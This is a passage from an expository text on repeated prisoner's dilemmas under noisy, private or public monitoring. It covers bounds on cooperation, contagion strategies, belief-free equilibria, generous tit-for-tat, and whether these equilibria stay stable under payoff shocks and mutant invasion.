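If the players cooperated in every round, payoffs would have no variance and the bound on the gain would be zero, so full cooperation is impossible with noisy signals. If the players both defect in the remaining rounds, the bound in the running example requires mutual defection in at least 0.2 per cent of rounds when ε = 0.1, and 8.5 per cent when ε = 0.4. When ε = 0.49, a player can cooperate in at most about 8 per cent of rounds.

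At moderate error rates the bound allows high payoffs, and meeting it doesn't guarantee that an equilibrium exists. For a prisoner's dilemma with g = l = 1, Sugaya and Wolitzky use it to derive a ceiling on the average payoff. With δ = 0.9, the ceiling is 0.997 when ε = 0.1 and 0.867 when ε = 0.4. They also prove a partial converse, that a folk theorem holds if signals are public and separate for each player, no signal is too rare, and χ²/(1 − δ) is large enough. But the sufficient value can be far above the necessary one. In a version of their example with very short periods, getting within 0.1 of full cooperation requires χ²/(1 − δ) to be at least 2, while their construction requires about 340.

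The bound grows with the square root of the future's weight relative to the present, so raising δ from 0.9 to 0.999 multiplies that weight by 111 but the bound by only 10.5. The whole future can't depend on each round's signal, because the same future payoffs have to deter cheating in every other round. Earlier results looked at one history at a time and did not account for this, so their bound could grow in proportion to 1/(1 − δ).

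Wolitzky explains the square root by imagining players who collect signals for T rounds and punish at the end if too many were bad. The punishment can be worth about T rounds of payoffs, but one act of cheating triggers it only by pushing the count of bad signals over the threshold. With ε = 0.1 and 100 rounds, an honest player's count has a standard deviation of 3, and the chance that it lands on any particular number is at most 13 per cent. With 10,000 rounds, the standard deviation is 30 and the chance is at most 1.3 per cent. The punishment is then a hundred times larger, but each act of cheating is ten times less likely to trigger it, so the deterrent is only ten times stronger.

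Playing more often is not a substitute for patience. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) compares three changes that are equivalent when monitoring is perfect: a lower interest rate, shorter periods between decisions, and a shorter delay before players receive accumulated information. When monitoring is imperfect, a lower interest rate always makes more cooperation possible, but the other two changes make less cooperation possible if the interest rate is already small. Shorter periods contain less information, and faster reports prevent players from judging several rounds together.

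Less frequent reports can therefore help. In the public version of the running example, suppose the players learn their signals two rounds at a time, and risk permanent defection only if both rounds contained at least one bad signal. Honest players face this risk after 3.6 per cent of two-round batches. If the risk is just high enough to deter cheating, their payoff is 0.950, compared with 0.906 when signals arrive every round.

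### When nobody knows which member cheated

Unlike players with separate signals, Green and Porter's firms can't shift future payoffs from a suspect to the others. They share one market price, and even if they suspected a particular firm, they couldn't punish only that firm.

If players can't tell from the signals which of them deviated, patience may not be enough to sustain full cooperation. Escobar and Llanes (2015), in *Cooperation Dynamics in Repeated Games of Adverse Selection*, cite a 1986 result by Roy Radner, Roger Myerson and Eric Maskin in which unobserved actions keep equilibrium payoffs below what is feasible, even for arbitrarily patient players. The formula 1 − g/(L − 1) shows how this can happen, since a group that can only punish everyone loses some payoff, and that loss doesn't shrink as δ rises.

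Cheating is also harder to detect in larger groups if members learn only the total number of bad signals. Suppose each of N people generates a signal with error rate ε = 0.1. Among 100 cooperators, the number of bad signals averages 10, with a standard deviation of 3, and a single cheat raises the average to 10.8. The detectability of one cheat is 7.11/N, because a cheat adds 0.8 to the average number of bad signals whatever the group's size, while the variance of that number is proportional to N. In a group of 43, cheating is about as hard to detect as it is between two players with ε = 0.4. For 100 members to have the same bound as one individually monitored player, other things being equal, the game would have to last about 900 rounds on average instead of ten.

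Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, proved a general result about groups like this. They used differential privacy, a condition that computer scientists devised to limit how much a published statistic can reveal about any one person in a database. Applied to a game, it means that one player's change of action can multiply the probability of any set of signals by at most e^κ, plus a small amount γ. (The usual symbol for κ is ε, which here already stands for the error rate.) If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, then in every equilibrium the players' actions are within

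η = δ/(1 − δ) × (κ + γ)

of an equilibrium of the one-round game.

The proof relies on the fact that a player can deviate for one round and then carry on as if nothing had happened. Since the deviation barely changes the signals, it changes the expected value of the future by at most κ + γ. The future has weight δ and the present 1 − δ, so fear of punishment can't make anyone give up more than η in a round. Play therefore approaches a one-round equilibrium as κ and γ approach zero. The result is slightly weaker with private signals, because play may instead approach a correlated equilibrium, in which each player responds to private information that may be related to the others'.

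For example, suppose an inspector checks k of n players at random each round and publishes what they did. Then κ = 0 and γ = k/n. If δ = 0.9 and a player who cheats gains a fifth of the range of payoffs, full cooperation requires 9k/n to be at least 0.2, so the inspector must check at least 2.2 per cent of the players each round. Checking ten players might be enough in a group of 400 but not in a group of 1,000. Pai and colleagues also apply the theorem to a version of Green and Porter's cartel. As the number of firms grows, each has less influence on the price, and for any fixed discount factor collusion eventually becomes impossible.

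The theorem is weak for small groups. With two players and ε = 0.1, η is 7.2, while payoffs range only from 0 to 1, partly because Pai and colleagues' limit grows with 1/(1 − δ) rather than with its square root. However, their limit constrains what players do in each round, while Sugaya and Wolitzky's bound constrains only their average behaviour. Pai and colleagues point out that the result also rules out equilibria worse than any in the one-round game. This doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, because the one-round equilibrium is already the worst outcome players can force on each other.

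Large groups can cooperate without identifying cheats if each action has a strong effect on somebody. Wolitzky describes a population of N people who meet in random pairs every round to play the prisoner's dilemma. Players don't know who their partner is. They see that partner's action exactly but learn nothing about the other pairs. A victim of cheating will probably never meet the cheat again, and wouldn't recognize them anyway, so the victim can't single them out for punishment.

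In 1992 Kandori showed that "contagion strategies" can still deter cheating. Everyone cooperates until they meet a defector, and then defects against everyone forever. After one player cheats, the number of defectors roughly doubles each round until most of the population is defecting, so the original cheat suffers along with everyone else. Half of a population of 1,000 is defecting after about ten rounds, and half of a population of a million after about twenty. Since the time this takes grows only with the logarithm of the population size N, these strategies form a Nash equilibrium in very large populations if (1 − δ) log N is small enough.

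The threat isn't quite credible, though, because a patient player who meets a defector in the first round may prefer to keep cooperating for a while to slow the contagion. Glenn Ellison solved this in 1994 by making the punishment milder, for example by using a public random event to restart cooperation from time to time. The punishment is just severe enough that a player is indifferent between cooperating and cheating while everyone else cooperates. Once someone else has defected, cooperating prevents less damage, so the player strictly prefers to defect and the contagion spreads.

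In Kandori's version, a single mistake eventually destroys cooperation in the whole population. In Ellison's version, cooperation can survive rare mistakes, but Wolitzky stresses that the proof fixes the population size before making the error rate small. If each of 1,000 players defects by mistake 1 per cent of the time, there are ten mistakes per round on average, and almost every round has at least one. A few people who always defect are a problem for any strategy available to anonymous players.

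Even under complete anonymity, players can respond to cheating without punishing everyone. Joyee Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky assign one player to defect for a block of rounds while the others cooperate. If a second player also defects, the others can tell from the number of defections they meet. With this idea and much more complicated strategies, they proved a full folk theorem for anonymous random matching in 2020, but it requires extremely patient players. Wolitzky concludes that cooperation among completely anonymous players isn't realistic in a very large population. When strangers do cooperate on that scale, as on Uber or Airbnb, they have some record of their past behavior.

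## Belief-free equilibria

Under private monitoring, simple trigger strategies fail because when you get a bad signal, you have to guess what your partner has seen, and your best guess makes punishing unattractive. In a belief-free equilibrium, you don't have to guess, because your partner's strategy makes cooperating and defecting equally good for you in every round, whatever signals your partner has received. Since your choices don't affect your own payoff, you may as well follow a strategy that makes your partner indifferent too.

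Piccione (2002), in *The Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, used this idea to prove what he called a partial folk theorem for almost perfect monitoring. Ely and Välimäki (1999), in *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved the folk theorem for sufficiently patient players with sufficiently accurate signals, even if the signals are independent. Olszewski (2007), in *A Simple Exposition of Belief-Free Equilibria in Repeated Games*, credits Piccione with the first equilibrium of this kind and Ely and Välimäki with a much simpler construction.

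### A good state and a bad state

In the version Wolitzky teaches, each player is in one of two private states, good or bad. A player in the good state cooperates, and after a bad signal moves to the bad state with probability p. A player in the bad state defects, and after a good signal returns to the good state with probability r. Otherwise the state stays the same.

Let V be your average payoff from now on if your partner is in the good state, and W your average payoff if they are in the bad state. Suppose they are in the good state. If you cooperate, you get 1 now, and they see a bad signal by mistake with probability ε. If you defect, you get 1 + g now, and they see a bad signal with probability 1 − ε. You are indifferent if both choices are worth V:

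V = (1 − δ) × 1 + δ[V − εp(V − W)]

V = (1 − δ)(1 + g) + δ[V − (1 − ε)p(V − W)]

If your partner is in the bad state, cooperating costs you l now but makes a good signal more likely. Both choices have to be worth W:

W = (1 − δ)(−l) + δ[W + (1 − ε)r(V − W)]

W = (1 − δ) × 0 + δ[W + εr(V − W)]

That makes four equations in the four unknowns V, W, p and r. Subtracting the first from the second gives

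δp(V − W) = (1 − δ)g/(1 − 2ε),

and putting this back into the first gives V. The other pair gives W in the same way:

V = 1 − εg/(1 − 2ε) and W = εl/(1 − 2ε).

In the running example, V is 1 − 0.1 × 0.357/0.8 = 0.955 and W is 0.045. Their difference is 0.911, so p = 0.0357/(0.9 × 0.8 × 0.911) = 0.054. Since g and l are equal, r is also 0.054. Two players who both start in the good state get 0.955 each, although they ignore about 95 per cent of bad signals.

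Grim trigger failed in the history where you cooperate in the first round and get a bad signal. In that history, you still know that the signal is wrong and that your partner is very probably still cooperating. But now your future payoff depends only on your partner's state. It averages 0.950 whether you cooperate or defect from here on, so you are willing to start punishing with probability 0.054.

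Your partner must punish bad signals with exactly the probability that makes you indifferent between cooperating and cheating. If they punished more often, you would strictly prefer to cooperate while they were in the good state. You would then refuse to punish them for a signal you knew to be wrong, so they could cheat without being punished. If they punished less often, you would cheat. The right probability depends on the discount factor δ, and *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) finds that mixed actions are difficult to enforce when an equilibrium has to hold as the discount factor changes.

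A little noise changes the solution only a little, unlike in Wolitzky's two-period game. With ε = 0, the same equations give V = 1, W = 0 and p = 0.040, and they work whenever δ is at least both g/(1 + g) and l/(1 + l). In the running example, grim trigger needs the same patience under perfect monitoring.

The equations also depend only on the probability that your partner's signal is wrong, not on how that signal is related to yours. The correlation that made punishment credible for Bhaskar and van Damme's fruit traders is therefore irrelevant here, and the same strategies are an equilibrium whether the signals are independent, correlated or public.

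### Where the loss comes from

The players lose 0.045 each compared with full cooperation. By the formula for V, this loss is

εg/(1 − 2ε) = g/(L − 1),

where L, the likelihood ratio of a single bad signal, is (1 − ε)/ε, or 9.

The previous section gave the same formula for players who share public signals and punish together. When those players punished only after both signals were bad, L was also 9, and they also got 0.955. Keeping the signals private therefore doesn't lower payoffs relative to that scheme.

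As before, V does not depend on the discount factor δ. If δ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, a stay in the bad state reduces the player's payoff by more, measured in one-round payoffs, so p falls from 5.4 to 0.5 per cent.

Iwasaki, Sekiguchi and colleagues note in *Repeated multimarket contact with observation errors* (2016) that Ely and Välimäki's strategy gives the highest average payoff of any belief-free equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma. In the running example, that payoff is 0.955. This leaves a lot of room for improvement, since the general bound in the previous section requires defection in only 0.2 per cent of rounds.

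Players who meet in several prisoner's dilemmas at once can do better by judging the signals from all the games together. Iwasaki and colleagues construct a strategy in which the chance of punishment isn't simply proportional to the number of bad signals, and a punisher defects in only some of the games. With enough games, the payoff per game exceeds V. Two games are not enough in the running example, where their formula gives about 0.87 per game.

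### Generous tit-for-tat

A player using the two-state strategy punishes rarely but for a long time. If you cooperate steadily, a partner in the bad state takes about 20 rounds on average to return to the good state, which is longer than most games last. A second version, generous tit-for-tat, depends only on the last signal. The player cooperates with probability a after a good signal and with a lower probability b after a bad one. The difference a − b is the retaliation intensity, which is 1 for ordinary tit-for-tat.

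Suppose your partner plays this way. Defecting gains you g now, whatever they are doing, because g and l are equal. Cooperating instead raises the chance that they see a good signal by 1 − 2ε. A good signal raises the chance that they cooperate next round by a − b, and their cooperation is worth 1 + g to you whatever you do yourself. Their behaviour after that depends on later signals, so there are no further effects to count. You are indifferent if

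g = δ(1 − 2ε)(a − b)(1 + g),

which gives

a − b = g/[δ(1 − 2ε)(1 + g)].

Aoyagi and colleagues derive this formula as a prediction for their experiment. With ε = 0.1, it gives 0.263/(0.9 × 0.8) = 0.37. Against ordinary tit-for-tat, cooperating was worth 0.977 in future payoffs. Retaliating 37 per cent as strongly reduces that to 0.357, which equals the immediate payoff a player gives up by cooperating.

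The formula fixes only the difference between a and b. The most cooperative choice is to always cooperate after a good signal and to cooperate with probability 0.63 after a bad one. But players who cooperate with probability 0.37 after a good signal and never after a bad one are also in equilibrium, and they hardly cooperate.

Two players who open with cooperation and use the cooperative pair get 0.955 each, exactly as in the two-state version. Both strategies also punish a partner who always cooperates by the same amount, about a third of a round per game. Generous tit-for-tat spreads this punishment over many games, while the two-state strategy punishes in roughly one game in 21, defecting for about seven rounds each time.

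Generous tit-for-tat also recovers quickly from errors. One player's defection raises the chance that the other defects in the next round by 0.8 × 0.37 = 0.29, and the chance that the first player defects in the round after that by 0.29², which is less than 0.09. Under ordinary tit-for-tat, each defection raises the chance of a defection in reply by 0.8. In the long run, players using ordinary tit-for-tat cooperate half the time, while those using the generous version cooperate 95 per cent of the time.

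If g and l differ, the gain from defecting depends on what the partner is doing, so each player needs a slightly more complicated rule that uses their own last action as well as the signal.

### Why noisier signals call for harsher retaliation

The retaliation formula has 1 − 2ε in the denominator, so players should react more strongly to less reliable signals. These are the values for the running example at different error rates:

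| Error rate ε | Chance of punishing a bad signal (two-state version) | Retaliation intensity (generous tit-for-tat) | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 0.29 | 1.000 |
| 0.01 | 4.1% | 0.30 | 0.996 |
| 0.1 | 5.4% | 0.37 | 0.955 |
| 0.2 | 8.7% | 0.49 | 0.881 |
| 0.3 | 21.4% | 0.73 | 0.732 |
| 0.35 | 79.4% | 0.97 | 0.583 |

Under the formula, a player should retaliate twice as strongly when ε rises from 0.1 to 0.3. A player who treats a bad signal as evidence would instead retaliate less. In the earlier example with 5 per cent constant defectors, the same rise in ε lowers the probability of guilt after one bad signal from 32 to 11 per cent, so it seems natural to be more lenient.

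Retaliation here does not depend on what you believe, because its purpose is to set your partner's incentives, which depend on how your behaviour responds to their action. In the running example, an action has to change the other player's next action with probability 0.29, whatever the error rate. When ε = 0.3, the signal transmits only 40 per cent of the difference between cooperating and defecting, so you have to respond to it with intensity 0.73 to reach 0.29. The same reasoning predicts equal retaliation in Aoyagi and colleagues' public and private treatments, and less in their perfect-monitoring treatment. They note that, contrary to this prediction, laboratory subjects respond more strongly to accurate signals.

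The intensity cannot exceed 1, because a probability cannot change by more than that. So the strategy requires

δ(1 − 2ε)(1 + g) ≥ g,

and in the running example this holds up to ε = 0.354. At that point generous tit-for-tat has become ordinary tit-for-tat, and the players still get 0.57 each. With any more noise, even copying every signal is too weak to deter cheating. The two-state version fails at the same error rate, where p reaches 1.

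Greater patience barely raises this limit, which rises only to 0.368 as δ approaches 1. Above that noise level, permanent defection is the only belief-free equilibrium under the general theory below. A larger temptation to defect lowers the limit considerably. In Olszewski's example, where g and l are both 1, the retaliation intensity is close to a half even with almost no noise, and with δ = 0.9 the strategy fails above ε = 0.22.

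### The general theory

Ely and colleagues named these equilibria and worked out which payoffs they can produce in any two-player game. They call a pair of strategies belief-free if, after every possible pair of private histories, each player's plan for the rest of the game is a best reply to the other's. The plan would still be optimal if the player learned exactly what the partner had seen. Every belief-free equilibrium is therefore a sequential equilibrium, but many sequential equilibria, including Sekiguchi's mixture of grim trigger and constant defection, are not belief-free.

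In a belief-free equilibrium, a player's optimal actions in a given round don't depend on either player's history. Ely and colleagues call the two players' sets of optimal actions the regime for that round. In the strategies above, the regime is always the same, with both C and D optimal for both players. Other equilibria switch between regimes on a fixed schedule. In some rounds, for example, one player may have to defect while the other is indifferent.

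Any strategy that stays within the regimes is a best reply, so strategies from different belief-free equilibria with the same schedule are interchangeable. If you play your strategy from one and your partner plays theirs from another, both are still best replies, because each uses only actions that the schedule allows. For example, you could use the cooperative version of generous tit-for-tat, with probabilities 1 and 0.63, against a partner who uses the uncooperative version, with 0.37 and 0. If you open with cooperation and they open with defection, you get 0.045 and they get 0.955, but neither of you could do better by changing strategy.

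Each player's payoff thus depends only on the partner's strategy. For a given schedule, the equilibrium payoffs form a product set, meaning that any payoff possible for one player can occur with any payoff possible for the other. In the running example, this set is a square in which each player's payoff can be anything from 0.045 to 0.955. A player can give the partner an intermediate payoff by choosing the starting state at random.

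To find such sets, Ely and colleagues adapted self-generation, the method described earlier for public signals. Their version, strong self-generation, treats the two players separately rather than working with pairs of payoffs. An interval of possible payoffs for you qualifies if, for each payoff in it, your partner has an action for today, possibly random, and promised payoffs for tomorrow that also lie in the interval. The promises may depend only on what your partner does and sees. Every action that the regime allows you must give you exactly that payoff, and no other action may give you more. Because all your allowed actions give you the same payoff, your partner can keep track of your promised payoff without knowing your history.

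Suppose your partner owes you 0.955. They cooperate today and, after a good signal, owe you 0.955 again. After a bad signal, they owe you 0.05 less. They can deliver the reduced amount with a lottery between the two ends of the interval, moving to the bad state, which is worth 0.045 to you, with probability 0.054. This works for any payoff inside the interval, so two states are always enough if the players have a public random device to choose the regime. (Patient players don't need the device, because they can rotate through the regimes in a fixed order.)

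The method also finds the largest such set for a given random choice of regimes. It starts with all feasible payoffs, discards those that cannot be generated, and repeats with what remains. Ely and colleagues prove that this process converges to the set of all payoffs that belief-free equilibria can reach with that choice of regimes. They also prove that, for very patient players, making signals less informative never adds belief-free payoffs.

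### Rewards and punishments in other games

When players are very patient and signals are almost perfect, two numbers for each player and regime determine which equilibrium payoffs are possible. The reward level is the highest payoff your partner can guarantee you, whichever of your allowed actions you choose. The punishment level is the lowest payoff your partner can hold you to, whichever action you choose, allowed or not. Your partner can use only their own allowed actions in both cases. For both players, the average reward level across regimes must be above the average punishment level, because otherwise a partner cannot respond to your conduct.

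When both players may use both actions in the prisoner's dilemma, your partner can guarantee you at least 1 by cooperating and hold you to at most 0 by defecting. Every payoff between 0 and 1 is therefore possible for each player. Ely and colleagues describe the prisoner's dilemma as exceptional because one of a player's actions is good for the other player and one is bad, whatever the other player does.

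Changing regimes extends the set of equilibrium payoffs to include the unequal ones in the folk theorem. For example, if you defect every fourth round while your partner always cooperates, you get an average of 1.09 and they get 0.66. In every fourth round, your partner ignores the signal about you and has to be willing to cooperate even though you are certain to defect. Cooperating gives them −0.357 and defecting would give them 0, so their reward level in that round is below their punishment level. In the other three rounds, their reward level is 1 and their punishment level is 0. Their reward level therefore averages 0.66 and their punishment level averages 0, which leaves enough room to repay them for what they lost in the fourth round.

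This works as long as you defect freely in fewer than 74 per cent of rounds. Near that limit, you get almost 1.26 and your partner gets almost nothing, which is the most unequal division the folk theorem allows. In Olszewski's game the limit is 50 per cent. He shows that if one player defects freely in every second round, the remaining rounds aren't quite enough to reward the other, because some of the punishment probabilities would have to exceed 1. He instead lets the first player defect freely in m out of every 2m + 1 rounds, which is just enough to keep those probabilities from exceeding 1.

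Most games lack an action that is good for the partner whatever the partner does. Ely and colleagues give this example, in which the first number is the payoff of the player who chooses the row:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, −1 | −1, 2 |
| Bottom | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

The only Nash equilibrium of the one-round game is for the row player to choose Top with probability 2/5 and the column player to choose Left with probability 2/5. Each player's expected payoff is then 1/5, and neither can force the other below that. They could average 1/2 each if the row player chose Top in every round and the column player alternated between Left and Right. With perfect monitoring, patient players can sustain this.

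In a belief-free equilibrium they can't. Suppose first that both actions are allowed to both players. To reward the row player, the column player needs a choice that pays the row player well against both Top and Bottom. Left gives the row player 2 against Top but −1 against Bottom, and Right gives −1 against Top and 1 against Bottom. Choosing Left with probability 2/5 gives the best guarantee, 1/5. But the same choice is the harshest punishment, so the reward and punishment levels are both 1/5. The row player faces the same problem when rewarding or punishing the column player.

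Changing regimes creates room for rewards in the prisoner's dilemma, but it cannot do so here. Suppose the row player has to choose Top in some rounds. The column player can then give the row player as much as 2 or hold them to 1/5, a difference of 1.8 between reward and punishment. However, the column player has to be willing to choose Left for −1 when Right would give 2, so their reward level is 3 below their punishment level. The two differences add up to −1.2. In none of the nine possible regimes do they add up to more than zero, so no schedule of regimes can make both positive on average. The only belief-free payoff is therefore 1/5 each, however patient the players are and however accurate their signals.

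Other games fall between these extremes. In the Stag Hunt, where cooperating is the best reply to a partner who cooperates, belief-free equilibria reach the best outcome for both players but miss some unequal payoffs that the folk theorem includes. In the Battle of the Sexes, where two players want to meet but prefer different places, patient players with accurate signals can get only averages of the one-round equilibrium payoffs. Folk theorems for such games, and for many games with more than two players, need more elaborate strategies. Olszewski notes that the simple construction doesn't extend easily to larger groups.

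## Whether strategies built on indifference are stable

In the running example, a player using the cooperative version of generous tit-for-tat cooperates with probability 0.63 after a bad signal. Against a partner who does the same, the player earns a payoff of 0.955, but would earn the same by always cooperating, always defecting, or tossing a coin every round. The player's own payoffs therefore give no reason to choose 0.63, yet the equilibrium fails if players choose another number. Because of this, game theorists have asked whether anything else could keep players at 0.63.

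### Small shocks to payoffs

The standard defence of mixed strategies comes from John Harsanyi, who in 1973 supposed that each player's payoffs vary with small shocks the other player can't see. Cooperating is slightly more attractive than usual on some days and slightly less on others. Each player then almost always strictly prefers one action, but the choice looks random to the other player. A mixed equilibrium is purifiable if equilibria of the game with shocks approach it as the shocks shrink to zero.

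Generous tit-for-tat may not be stable under small private changes in payoffs. Suppose that in every round you get a small private bonus or penalty for cooperating, and that your partner responds only to their last signal about you. Since g and l are equal in the running example, cooperating lowers your payoff that round by 0.357 whatever your partner does. It also raises the chance that they cooperate next round by the same amount whatever signal you have just seen. You therefore need the same bonus to cooperate after a good signal as after a bad one, so you cooperate equally often after both. The same is true of your partner. But if neither of you responds to signals, cooperating now doesn't make the other more likely to cooperate later, so each of you defects unless your bonus exceeds 0.357.

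Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2008), in *Purification in the Infinitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, proved a general result about the strategies of Ely and Välimäki in which players mix according to what happened in the last round. They studied these strategies under perfect monitoring and added independent private shocks in every round. For almost any distribution of the shocks, no equilibria with one round of memory approach the original one. (In a 2004 version, Bhaskar and colleagues stated the result differently: finite memory is enough only if both players mix in the same proportions after every history.)

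With unlimited memory, however, any equilibrium that gives both actions positive probability after every history is purifiable. Roughly, for you to cooperate less often after your partner defects, cooperating must then give you a slightly lower payoff, so your partner's later behaviour has to depend on that defection. But your partner also acts on shocks, and will respond to the old defection only if your behaviour in a still later round depends on it too, and so on without end. The players have therefore replaced a simple rule and random choice with a rule that depends very slightly on everything that has happened so far.

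That rescue also requires both players to have seen the same actions. With private signals, your partner doesn't know what you saw, so they can't easily adjust your incentives to it. Pęski's theorem that payoff shocks and finite memory eliminate cooperation covers private monitoring, but it assumes infinitely many possible signals, and the running example has two.

Players could use old signals as a source of random numbers instead of randomising. They would still be indifferent, however, and so would have no reason to use the signals as prescribed. Sekiguchi's mixture of grim trigger and constant defection is easier to defend because players randomise only when they choose their plan, so a single shock at the start can determine that choice.

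### An equilibrium for one discount factor

Even players who are willing to mix as prescribed have to know the discount factor. In the running example, generous tit-for-tat makes each cooperative choice cost 0.357 now and bring an expected 0.397 in the next round. The net gain is

−0.357 + 0.397δ,

which is zero only when δ is 0.9. If δ is really 0.95, cooperating is better by 0.02 and you should ignore bad signals. If it is 0.85, defecting is better by 0.02.

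People rarely know exactly how long a relationship will last, and the members of a firm or government differ in patience. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* therefore considers strategies that remain an equilibrium for every discount factor above some threshold. Under perfect monitoring, this requirement is easy to meet in the prisoner's dilemma. In the running example, grim trigger is an equilibrium for every δ above 0.26. Cooperation can also survive under public monitoring, where the earlier scheme with one-round punishments is an equilibrium for every δ above about 0.55.

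The result for private signals is much more restrictive. If signals are conditionally independent and every signal is possible after every pair of actions, only defection by both players in every round survives in the prisoner's dilemma. The running example meets both conditions.

The proof uses the formula above, which gives the difference in payoff between any two actions as a series in δ. The first term is this round's difference, the second is next round's difference multiplied by δ, and so on. If a player is indifferent over a whole interval of discount factors, the series is zero throughout that interval, which is possible only if every term is zero. The two actions must therefore give the same payoff this round. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting always gives g or l more than cooperating, so no player can be indifferent between the two over an interval of discount factors.

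The rest of the proof follows Matsushima's. With independent signals, players who have followed fixed plans so far can start to randomise or respond to signals only if they are indifferent, which the first step rules out. Players therefore never respond to anything, so they all defect.

In some other games, the players' indifference need not depend on the discount factor. In Hawk-Dove, where the best reply to an aggressive partner is to give way, the one-round game has an equilibrium in which both players randomise. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* describes patient players who both act peacefully in odd rounds and use their signals to choose between the two actions in even rounds. In even rounds, each player faces a partner who appears to choose with the same probabilities as in the one-round equilibrium, so both actions give the same expected payoff in that round.

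Suppose both players use the strategy for δ = 0.9, but δ is really 0.95. Switching to constant cooperation gains a player 0.02 in each round in which the strategy would have defected. This happens in about one round in twenty, so the average gain is about 0.001 per round. If δ is really 0.85, constant defection gains about 0.019 per round. Neither error in δ creates a strong temptation to deviate, and players who ignore gains this small could keep using the strategy. The theorem is also limited to conditionally independent signals, which its proof needs. The paper calls this condition "non-generic" because almost any small change to the signals would introduce some correlation.

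### Mutants who always defect

Perhaps players don't need a reason to mix correctly if they copy strategies that have done well. Heller (2017), in *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria*, examined this possibility in a large population whose members play the repeated game in pairs. Everyone starts with the same strategy, and then a small group of mutants tries another. The original strategy is evolutionarily stable if every such group does worse than the incumbents. A mutant strategy that is not a best reply to the incumbents fails immediately, because rare mutants mostly meet incumbents. If it is a best reply, the outcome depends on how each strategy does against mutants.

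Constant defection is one of the best replies to generous tit-for-tat. These are the average payoffs in the running example:

| | Against generous tit-for-tat | Against constant defection |
|---|---|---|
| Generous tit-for-tat | 0.955 | −0.251 |
| Constant defection | 0.955 | 0 |

The mutants do as well as the incumbents against incumbents and better against mutants, so they have the advantage at any population share. This is because mutants don't cooperate with each other, while incumbents forgive them about two thirds of the time. When mutants are 1 per cent of the population, their advantage is only 0.0025 per round, and bad luck could easily eliminate such a small group. But nothing pushes the population back towards generous tit-for-tat, and the mutants' advantage grows as they spread, until they have taken over and everybody gets 0.

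Heller argues that a belief-free equilibrium can be evolutionarily stable only if it repeats a one-round equilibrium regardless of history. The set of optimal actions in a belief-free equilibrium doesn't depend on history, so mutants can ignore history and play an equilibrium of the one-round game restricted to those actions. They lose nothing against incumbents, and they do at least as well against each other as incumbents do against them.

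In some games the mutants gain a strict advantage only if they coordinate, and noisy private signals are enough to let them do so. Each mutant can record whether its signal in a given earlier round matched its own action. With ε = 0.1, two mutants' records agree 82 per cent of the time, so the mutants can use these records to correlate their later actions.

Evolutionary stability is arguably too strict a test. Rock-paper-scissors has no strategy that passes even a weaker version, yet choosing each move a third of the time is a sensible prediction of average play. Heller responds with a much milder requirement, which a strategy fails only if a series of successful invasions leads away from it to some evolutionarily stable strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, belief-free cooperation fails even this test, usually after one invasion, because constant defection is itself evolutionarily stable.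 Mixtures of grim trigger and constant defection, which are not belief-free, also fail because players would include constant defection in the mixture only if it were a best reply.

Strict equilibria don't have this weakness. If signals are correlated closely enough, some of the bounded-recall strategies of Mailath and Morris are evolutionarily stable. For conditionally independent signals without communication, Heller found that defection was the only stable outcome in the prisoner's dilemma under every mechanism in the literature, but left open whether a new mechanism could make cooperation stable.

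Heller cites a result by Takuo Sugaya and Satoru Takahashi that, in general, only belief-free equilibria survive small changes in the monitoring structure. In these equilibria, a player's payoff doesn't depend on what the player does, which makes them robust to errors about signals but also lets defectors invade.

### Populations that see a few past actions

In *Observations on Cooperation*, Heller and Mohlin (2018) found a form of conditional cooperation that does resist mutants, in a different setting. Patient players from a very large population meet a new partner each round. Before acting, each player privately sees k randomly chosen actions that the partner took against other people. A few committed players follow fixed strategies regardless of their payoffs. At least one of those strategies randomises, so every possible record of k actions occasionally appears.

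The committed players make the records informative, since a partner with recorded defections is likelier to defect again. What players should do with this information depends on g and l. If g is greater than l, defecting gains most against a cooperator, so players have most reason to defect against partners with good records. A player who always defects then does better than one who sometimes cooperates, and universal defection is the only equilibrium that survives as the share of committed players shrinks to zero. (This assumes that players respond only to the partner's record. If they may use more complicated strategies, Heller and Mohlin show only that full cooperation is impossible.)

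If g is less than l and players see at least two actions, full cooperation is possible. Everyone cooperates with a partner who has no recorded defections and defects against one who has two or more. After exactly one, some players defect and others cooperate. If nobody punished a single defection, an occasional defection would almost never have consequences. If everybody did, each defection would provoke about k more, and cooperation would collapse. The share of players who punish a single defection is

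q = [l × P + g × (1 − P)]/[k(1 + l)],

where P is the probability that a partner with one recorded defection will defect now. With g = 1, l = 3, k = 2 and committed players who choose at random, P is 1/6 and so is q.

Players in Heller and Mohlin's equilibrium are also indifferent, but only after one recorded defection, and selection corrects the share of players who punish it. Those players earn more and become more common when there are too few of them, and earn less when there are too many. Generous tit-for-tat has no such correction. Heller and Mohlin's equilibrium also survives errors of observation if there are some committed players, who can be much rarer than the errors.

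The running example lies exactly on the boundary, since g equals l. Cooperation is possible there, but only defection is evolutionarily stable. Stable cooperation is easier to achieve if players also see what their partner's past opponents did, because it then requires only that g be less than (1 + l)/2. This limit is 0.679 in the running example, where g is 0.357. None of this helps two players who only ever meet each other, since they have no record of their partner's conduct elsewhere.

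### How generous to be

Biologists reached generous tit-for-tat by another route. In 1985 Per Molander asked how much forgiveness a tit-for-tat player can afford when actions sometimes go wrong. Suppose the player always cooperates after cooperation and cooperates with probability b after a defection. Errors are rare and both players are very patient. A partner who defects once and then returns to cooperation gains g and loses (1 − b)(1 + l) in the next round, while a partner who always defects gets b(1 + g) per round instead of 1. The most generous player who can deter both kinds of exploitation has

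b = min{1 − g/(1 + l), 1/(1 + g)}.

In the running example, both terms are 0.737, which gives a retaliation intensity of 0.263. When δ approaches 1 and ε approaches 0, the belief-free formula has the same value, so the most generous safe level also makes the partner indifferent. At the example's actual values of δ and ε, 0.737 would be too generous, and a partner would do better by defecting.

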